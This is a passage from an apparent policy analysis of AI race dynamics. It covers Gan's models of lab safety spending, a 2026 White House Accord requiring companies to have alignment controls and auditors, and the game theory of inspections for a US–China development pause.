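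If one lab alone adopted the best common pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding every lab. White wrote that Anthropic had begun to take voluntary steps towards Amodei's principles. In this model, such steps would reduce the risk but leave most of it in place.

### The White House Accord

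The main agreement among American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

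On December 3, 2026, the White House gave the companies until December 31 to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor").

The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Its audits might still make companies put more into safety. If every lab in the model raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the labs would also race harder, putting the remaining 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

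If the audits instead made safety research more productive, racing labs would offset between a quarter and a third of the gain by going faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same risk compensation.

Gan's model can't test whether inspections would help companies restrain each other, because each lab chooses one research share for the whole period and, unlike the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, never responds to what it sees. Gan acknowledges that labs might behave differently if they could observe each other's leads and change their plans.

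But the Accord would give companies little information about their rivals to respond to. It does not require them to publish audit results, and the audits cover safety controls, not the speed of development, so a company could pass every audit while accelerating. The regular meetings may prove more useful, because rivals could use them to agree on what auditors should measure and report. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests that the law should distinguish standards for safety or pace from agreements on prices or output.

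Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, which would slow them all to the pace set by the common rule. OpenAI's pretraining record does not do this, because it reports results without explaining how to achieve them. Anthropic's redactions protect the company's lead by keeping useful findings from its competitors. They are reasonable for a company that is still racing, but they do not reduce the competition.

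### The United States and China

Governments have much less access to each other's projects than METR has to Anthropic. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions," September 2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it is unlikely to expose a secret project unless something goes wrong and the responsible government reports it.

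Information about AI capabilities might not settle who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same results and each conclude that it was ahead.

Chips are easier to count. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited facilities. These measures mainly reveal conduct, although a chip count also shows how fast a country could develop AI if it broke the agreement.

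Plan A would also make research transparent, which could give a rival usable technology. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, if the leader's ideas spread twice as fast, the follower would catch up in about 8 months instead of 12, and the leader would have less time to respond to cheating.

Gan models the inspections as a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country that is caught gets 1, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, where p is the probability of being caught in time. This falls below the 2.5 from complying once p exceeds about 32 per cent, so inspections could deter a country with these payoffs even if they missed most cheating.

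But a government worried about national survival might not feel safe with a system that misses two out of three attempts. Better detection costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from joint restraint. At the start of the pause, inspections at that price would catch only about half of secret advances in time. Catching nine out of ten would cost about three and a half times as much.

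Cheaper inspections would make the agreement last much longer. In the example, it lasts about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. Doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the first day.

Gan's game counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the security risk of being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. If governments considered exposing their secrets to inspectors as costly as the monitoring itself, the total cost would double and no agreement would be possible. A method that proved a data centre was idle without revealing what it contained could therefore make a pause possible, even if it detected cheating no sooner.
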